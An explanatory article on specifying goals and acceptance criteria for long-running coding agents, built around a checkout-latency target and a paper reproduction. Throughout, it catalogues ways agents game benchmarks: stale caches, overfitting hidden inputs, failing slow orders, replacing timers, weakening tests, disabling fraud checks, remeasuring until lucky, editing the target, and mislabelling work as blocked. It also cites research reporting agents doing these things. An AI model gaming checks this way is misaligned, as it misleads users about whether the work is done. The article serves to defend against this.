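OpenAI also lists results that don't count as done. Latency of 135 milliseconds isn't enough, and neither is latency below 120 with failing tests. If the benchmark can't run, the agent has to say so.

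In all of these cases, the agent falls short honestly. The stronger goal protects much less against an agent that makes checkout worse but still gets a reading below 120 and passing tests. The goal's boundaries list the benchmark's data and the tests among the things the agent may use, which an agent could take as permission to edit them.

### Cheap ways to pass

A second agent can help find these gaps by reviewing the draft. Stack Overflow's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* suggests asking it for places "where an implementation could pass the written criteria while still violating the intent". For the checkout, such a review might go as follows.

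The agent could store prices in memory and stop looking them up, so customers would pay outdated prices. Benchmarks that repeat the same requests reward this. *PerfAgent* (2026) tested an agent on 100 slow programs, timing the same workload many times. A detector labelled 18 of the agent's fast solutions as hacks, and 14 of those involved stored results or other saved state. When the researchers timed only the first run, the number of hacks fell to 3. The clause should require the right price and leave the method open, because a cache that updates whenever a price changes is good engineering.

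The agent could also fit the code to the benchmark's inputs. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could speed up scientific code. With fixed inputs, one answer ran 5,309 times as fast as the original because it recognised inputs it had seen before, but on new inputs it ran 20 times as fast. Hiding the inputs didn't always prevent this kind of fitting. In one task, the agents could read the program that generated the visible inputs, and twelve answers relied on a pattern in that program that the task didn't guarantee.

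In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that shortcuts produced raw speedups as high as 492.8 times. When they reran such cases under a stricter task description, the remaining speedups ranged from 1.0 to 13.1 times. But they acknowledge that tuning a program to one fixed workload can be sound engineering if that is the workload it will face. The shop's hidden workload should therefore resemble real traffic, with its mix of basket sizes, currencies and new customers.

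The agent could also meet the latency target by making slow orders fail. Suppose 90 of 1,000 orders take longer than 120 milliseconds. If the checkout returns an error after 110 milliseconds, every reply arrives in time, but 9% of customers can't pay. The harness should therefore count a failed order as infinitely slow. It also needs a separate limit on errors, since p95 latency could still meet the target if 4% of orders failed. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* includes both latency and errors in the four "golden signals" that engineers should watch.

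The agent could also lower the p95 by adding fast requests. If the checkout page sends one quick extra request per order and the benchmark counts both, only 90 of 2,000 requests (4.5%) are slow. The p95 then falls below 120, although no order has become faster.

Even the way the benchmark sends requests matters. Suppose 100 orders arrive each second for ten seconds, and the server stalls for one of those seconds. At least 88 of the 1,000 orders then wait more than 120 milliseconds. But a test program that uses one connection and waits for each reply before sending the next request records only one slow request. Grafana's load-testing documentation, *open vs closed*, calls this undercounting "coordinated omission". In an example by Marc Brooker (2023), the 99th-percentile latency was under 1 millisecond when the client waited for replies and over 25 milliseconds when requests arrived independently.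 An agent that bundles background work into rare long stalls would look good on a test where the client waits.

An agent can also move delay to where the timer doesn't measure it. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for code on graphics chips, describes agents that pushed work onto background threads the timer didn't cover, and others that replaced the timing functions. A checkout agent could confirm the order before the payment goes through, or move a slow calculation to the basket page.

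The remaining tricks need no clever code. The agent could weaken a test, or turn off the fraud check while it measures. It could also repeat the measurement until a reading passes. If readings have a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds, a checkout whose true p95 is 121 milliseconds will read below 120 about 31% of the time, and an agent that measures ten times will get at least one such reading about 97% of the time. The agent could also edit the target, as the agent that wrote 150 into its progress file did.

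### The specification and the acceptance formula

Each row below closes one of these routes. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Cheap way to pass | Clause | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Use stale data | Every order charges the current price, and the fraud check reads the customer's current orders. The harness changes both during the test. | Invariant |
| Drop slow orders | A failed or missing order counts as infinitely slow, and at most 0.1% of orders fail. | Invariant |
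| Weaken the checks | The tests, the benchmark and their settings are read-only, and their fingerprints match the originals. | Invariant |
| Move the delay | The clock runs from the click on "pay" until the payment is authorised and the order saved. No other page slows by more than 5 ms. | Invariant |
| Fit the benchmark | The harness draws orders that resemble last month's traffic from a secret seed. A second secret seed supplies the final test. | Hidden workload |
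| Add easy requests or exploit stalls | The harness sends orders at a fixed rate, whether or not earlier ones have finished, and counts only orders. | Hidden workload |
| Turn off the fraud check for a while | The log shows the fraud check on throughout the run. | Run-level condition |
| Measure until lucky | The agent may request at most three final tests. | Run-level condition |
| Look busy | The harness keeps a change only if the average of ten readings falls by at least 2 ms. | Progress measure |
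| Lower the target | Only the user may change the target or the boundaries. The agent may propose a change with a measurement that the harness can repeat. | Revision rule |

The acceptance formula is

accept(run) = F(s_T) ∧ [I(s_c) for every checkpoint c] ∧ R(run)

where ∧ means "and". F is the final condition, that the average of ten p95 readings on the final workload is at most 118 milliseconds. I is true when all the invariants hold, and R is true when the log satisfies the run-level conditions. The checkpoints are the starting version and every version that the harness merges into the main copy.

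The limit is 118 ms rather than 120 ms because test results are noisy. A checkout with a true p95 of exactly 120 ms has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a single test. But a checkout at 119 ms, which meets the user's target, fails about 94% of the time, so the agent has to beat the target by a few milliseconds.

The progress measure doesn't appear in the formula. It determines which changes to keep and whether to continue, but a run that made steady progress to 130 still fails. The revision rule isn't in the formula either, because it governs who may change the numbers inside F and I.

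Counting the starting version as a checkpoint catches the common mistake of setting a limit that the shop already breaks. If 0.3% of orders already fail, no run can ever be accepted, and the user should learn this before the agent starts. Rejected attempts are not checkpoints, but the log covers them, so an agent can't turn off the fraud check on the live shop during an attempt it later abandons.

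After each attempt, the harness reports the p95 on the hidden workload and the name of any clause that failed. Budanaz and colleagues found that agents without a tool for scoring their attempts wrote code that ran at 0.88 times the speed of code from agents that could score and submit freely. Limiting agents to one final submission did not measurably slow their code, as long as they could score their attempts. The study used open-weight models on small pieces of code, but the arrangement suits the checkout too.

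Even a single reported number can leak information. One agent submitted code that slept for a time computed from the hidden input size, so that it could work out the size from the reported speed. This gained nothing because the final grade used a second secret seed.

### Stop conditions and budgets

The run also needs limits, for example 20 iterations or 24 hours, whichever comes first. OpenAI treats reaching a budget as a separate outcome from completing the goal. When Codex reaches its budget, it should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and obstacles, and name the next useful step. If Codex continues automatically and makes no tool call, the system suppresses the next automatic continuation so that Codex doesn't keep running without acting. Only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear a goal.

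It is hard to know how large a budget should be. On one set of tasks in *PerfAgent*, the share of solutions that matched a human expert rose from 75% to 79% when the budget doubled from $5 to $10 per task. *PerfAgent* ran each setting only once, so the difference could be noise. Its controller kept the fastest correct version instead of the last one, and any iteration policy should do the same. In one run, the fourth attempt was 5.87 times as fast as the original and the fifth was 5.85 times as fast.

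Limits on repairs also matter. *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, describes endless loops of helper agents and tests. The user asks for a fixed record of the goal and its acceptance gates that survives every compaction, and for a maximum number of review and repair rounds. This is one person's complaint, but both requests are easy to write into a specification.

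### Six iterations

The run below uses invented numbers. The p95 figures are in milliseconds, each an average of ten readings.

| Iteration | What the agent did | Visible benchmark | Hidden workload | What the harness did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | 180 | 183 | Recorded the baseline |
| 1 | Fetched all the items in a basket with one database query | 163 | 165 | Kept the change |
| 2 | Ran the stock and address checks at the same time | 149 | 152 | Kept the change |
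| 3 | Stored customers' order histories in memory | 96 | 151 | Rejected it, because the fraud check missed 23 of 40 planted frauds |
| 4 | Sent the confirmation email after saving the order | 139 | 141 | Kept the change |
| 5 | Rewrote the code that adds up the order | 138 | 140.4 | Discarded it, because the gain was below 2 ms |
| 6 | Timed the order-history lookup by itself | – | – | Repeated the measurement and stopped the run |

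Under the short goal, the run would have ended successfully at the third iteration. The visible benchmark sends orders from the same 50 customers, so the stored histories made the benchmark run very fast. The correctness tests passed because each one creates a new customer. Most customers in the hidden workload are new, so the stored histories hardly helped. Some customers there also place several orders within a minute, and the fraud check let the later orders through because it didn't account for the earlier ones.

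The agent may have done this in good faith, because an honest agent would also have been confident at 96 milliseconds that it had reached the stopping condition. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* tells users to think of a goal as a background task they needn't monitor, because Codex stops when it is confident that it has reached its stopping condition.

The clause about the clock allows the fourth iteration, even though it looks a bit like moving the delay elsewhere, because customers don't wait for the email.

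At the sixth iteration, the agent found that the lookup alone takes 124 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. Every order has to wait for the lookup, so the agent can't reach the target of 120 unless the lookup gets faster. Adding an index to a copy of the database cut the lookup to 7 milliseconds, but the agent's boundaries exclude the orders database itself, which other services also use. The agent therefore stopped and reported the best verified figure (141), the original target (120), the obstacle and the permission it needed, which was the right thing to do even though the run fails by the formula.

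The user can now add the index and resume the goal. Subtracting 117 from 141 isn't a valid way to predict the result. Percentiles don't add up that way, because the orders with the slowest lookups aren't necessarily the ones that are slow elsewhere.

The agent should have timed the lookup before its first edit. *SOL-ExecBench* estimates the shortest runtime that the hardware allows for each task and flags anything faster for inspection. If the agent had recorded a floor of 124, the reading of 96 alone would have raised an alarm, and the user would have heard about the index on the first evening. A clause requiring the agent to time every outside call before its first edit is worth adding.

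### A proxy win that still passes

Suppose the user adds the index, and the agent then prioritizes small baskets whenever the server is busy. Orders with more than 50 items, which are 3% of the total, now wait four seconds. The run still satisfies the formula because the p95 on realistic hidden orders is 112 milliseconds, no order fails, and the prices are right. But if the large orders come from restaurants and schools that account for a third of the shop's revenue, the user is much worse off.

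A limit on the 99th percentile would catch this case, but the agent could then neglect the slowest 1%. Limits for each basket size would be better, although somebody has to think of basket size first.

*GSO* (2025), a benchmark of software optimisation tasks, acknowledges that its speed measure leaves out memory use and maintainability. An agent could likewise pass every clause above with code that triples the server bill or that nobody on the team can read. A person should still read the final changes, which is feasible here because the harness kept only a few.

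### Reproducing a research paper

Many long tasks have no numeric target like 120 milliseconds. OpenAI's example is *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper by Buehler, Gonon, Teichmann and Wood. A bank that has sold an option hedges by trading other assets to offset the risk. *Deep Hedging* examines whether neural networks can learn strategies that match those derived from a mathematical model, including when trading has costs.

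"Reproduce the paper" is a poor goal because it doesn't specify which results matter or what counts as reproducing them. OpenAI's better version is to produce the strongest reproduction that the available materials support. The agent has to attempt every headline result and finish with a report that separates what it reproduced, what it only approximated, what it could not replay exactly and what remains uncertain.

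Codex rebuilt the pricing and hedging calculations and reproduced a reference price. It trained new networks for several experiments and recovered the published relationship between trading costs and prices in one standard model. It could not replay the original training, because the paper doesn't provide the random seeds, the simulated market paths or the saved networks. One entry in the final ledger covers the claim that deep hedging approximates the model's hedge when trading is free. It lists the route, the evidence and the missing materials, and labels the result a close approximate reproduction.

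These labels are vulnerable to the same kind of attack as the latency target. The table gives possible ways for a user to define and check them.

| Label | When the agent may use it | Cheap misuse | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A script recomputes the result from the paper's formulas | Copying the published number | A fresh agent runs the script in an empty folder |
| Approximate | A newly trained network comes within a tolerance set beforehand | Training many networks and reporting the closest | The agent fixes the seeds first and reports every run |
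| Blocked | Something that the claim needs is unavailable | Calling difficult work blocked | The entry names the missing item, and a second agent spends an hour looking for a way round |

The second row matters because, if a flawed method lands within the tolerance 10% of the time by luck, an agent that trains 20 networks has an 88% chance of getting at least one within the tolerance.

The final condition is that every claim on a list fixed at the start has a label that passes its check. No particular claim has to be confirmed, so an honest partial reproduction counts as success. However, an agent could try to label everything "blocked", and the only safeguard against this is the hour spent by the second agent. If the paper matters, the user should read the blocked entries personally.

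### A contract for every step

OpenAI's goal is one contract for the whole run, and the agent that does the work also audits it. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a system from Alibaba, writes a new contract for each step and has a separate agent audit the work. Each contract states the immediate goal, the acceptance criteria, the boundaries and the earlier evidence relevant to the step.

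A manager keeps the record of the task and writes the contracts, but can't view or operate the computer. An executor starts with an empty context and carries out one contract. An auditor with read-only tools then inspects the result. The auditor sees the executor's report but not the transcript of its work. It rates the step as complete, incomplete or blocked, and rates its integrity as clean, suspect or a violation. An item becomes "completed" in the record only with a clean audit.

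After each audit, the manager can order another step, declare the task done, declare it blocked, or ask the user for information or permission. In the reproduction, the agent could ask whether someone can write to the paper's authors for the missing seeds. The system allows at most 25 rounds, with limits per round of 30 minutes for the executor and 5 each for the manager and the auditor, so a run can last at most 16 hours and 40 minutes.

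Contracts for single steps can also protect evidence that the next step would destroy. In one test, an agent had to repair a spreadsheet and take screenshots before and after. Working alone, it changed the spreadsheet before it had taken all the "before" screenshots, and scored 0.45. With the harness, the missing screenshots stayed on record as a pending requirement, so the next executor took them first, and the score was 0.87. The checkout's baseline also has to be measured before the checkout is changed.

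The team compared Claude Code with and without the harness, using the model Qwen 3.7-Plus. On 114 tasks that combine desktop programs with the command line, the harness raised the pass rate from 51.8% to 80.7% but used 2.3 times as many tokens. On command-line tasks, it raised the pass rate from 69.7% to 77.2% with 24% fewer tokens. A gain on a third benchmark is harder to interpret because the harness could use the command line there, while the baseline could only operate the screen.

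Auditing didn't help everywhere. On the command-line benchmark's data-science tasks, the pass rate fell from 79.2% to 66.7%, a difference of three runs out of 24. The team says some correctness conditions there depend on hidden thresholds or conventions, and that a misread contract can lead to "a confidently verified wrong answer". The auditor inspects the work independently, but the manager's reading of the task determines what the auditor looks for.

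### When a longer specification hurts

Each clause added to a specification can introduce an error. If the user mistypes the arrival rate in the hidden workload as ten times too high, the agent will spend the night preparing the shop for customers who never come, and every check will pass. Stack Overflow warns that such failures are harder to diagnose than ordinary bugs because the code is coherent and passes the tests. Anthropic keeps its planning agent's specification high-level because errors in technical detail spread furthest. The specification therefore needs its own review before the run starts.

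False alarms also add up. If each of ten clauses wrongly fails 0.5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 iterations is 63%.

Rules can also make an agent too cautious. *PerfAgent* tested an agent on optimising 102 programs. When the agent received only timing results after each attempt, it matched a human expert on 33.3% of them. When it also received test results, its solutions were correct more often (96.1% against 91.2%), but it matched the expert on only 24.5%. With test results and a profile of where the time went, it matched the expert on 44.1%. On a second benchmark, test results alone neither helped nor hurt the speed, and each setting ran only once, so the drop may be partly chance. Still, the results suggest giving an agent diagnostic information along with each new constraint.

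Extra guidance can also make no difference. Budanaz and colleagues gave agents written advice on the programming language they were using. Over 20 comparisons, the code was 1.05 times as fast with the advice, which the researchers treat as no change.

As a rough test, a clause is worth including if the chance that it catches a problem, multiplied by the hours lost if the problem is missed, exceeds the time needed to write and maintain the clause. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent serves stale prices, and that refunds and apologies would take 40 hours. A clause against this would save two hours on average and take perhaps 20 minutes to write. A clause against extra quick requests might prevent a 0.5% chance of losing ten hours, saving three minutes on average. The table includes it only because the fixed arrival rate covers it with no extra work.

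It is easy to forget to maintain specifications. After a few weeks, a project can contain the original design, three generated plans and a specification for classes that no longer exist. An agent can't tell which still apply and may try to follow them all. Stack Overflow recommends deleting text that only restates what the code does and keeping what the code can't express, such as business reasons, safety limits and things the product intentionally shouldn't do.

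The right length also depends on the work. Stack Overflow argues that routine work such as data conversion benefits from detailed, executable checks because it is easy to test. Handovers between agents also need precise contracts, because one agent treats another's misunderstanding as fact. Exploratory work needs less detail, mainly the limits, the evidence required and the decisions reserved for people. These are one writer's unmeasured judgements, but they fit the two examples here. The checkout has a number to protect, so its specification has ten clauses, while the reproduction mostly needs rules about evidence.

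OpenAI recommends an ordinary request for a one-line edit, a simple explanation or a short code review. It also advises against setting a goal when the end point is vague, as in "make this better". In that case, the user can describe the work in plain language, have Codex draft the goal and then tighten the draft. If the user still can't say what would count as finished, making a few short requests and checking each result will probably achieve more than a night of unattended work.
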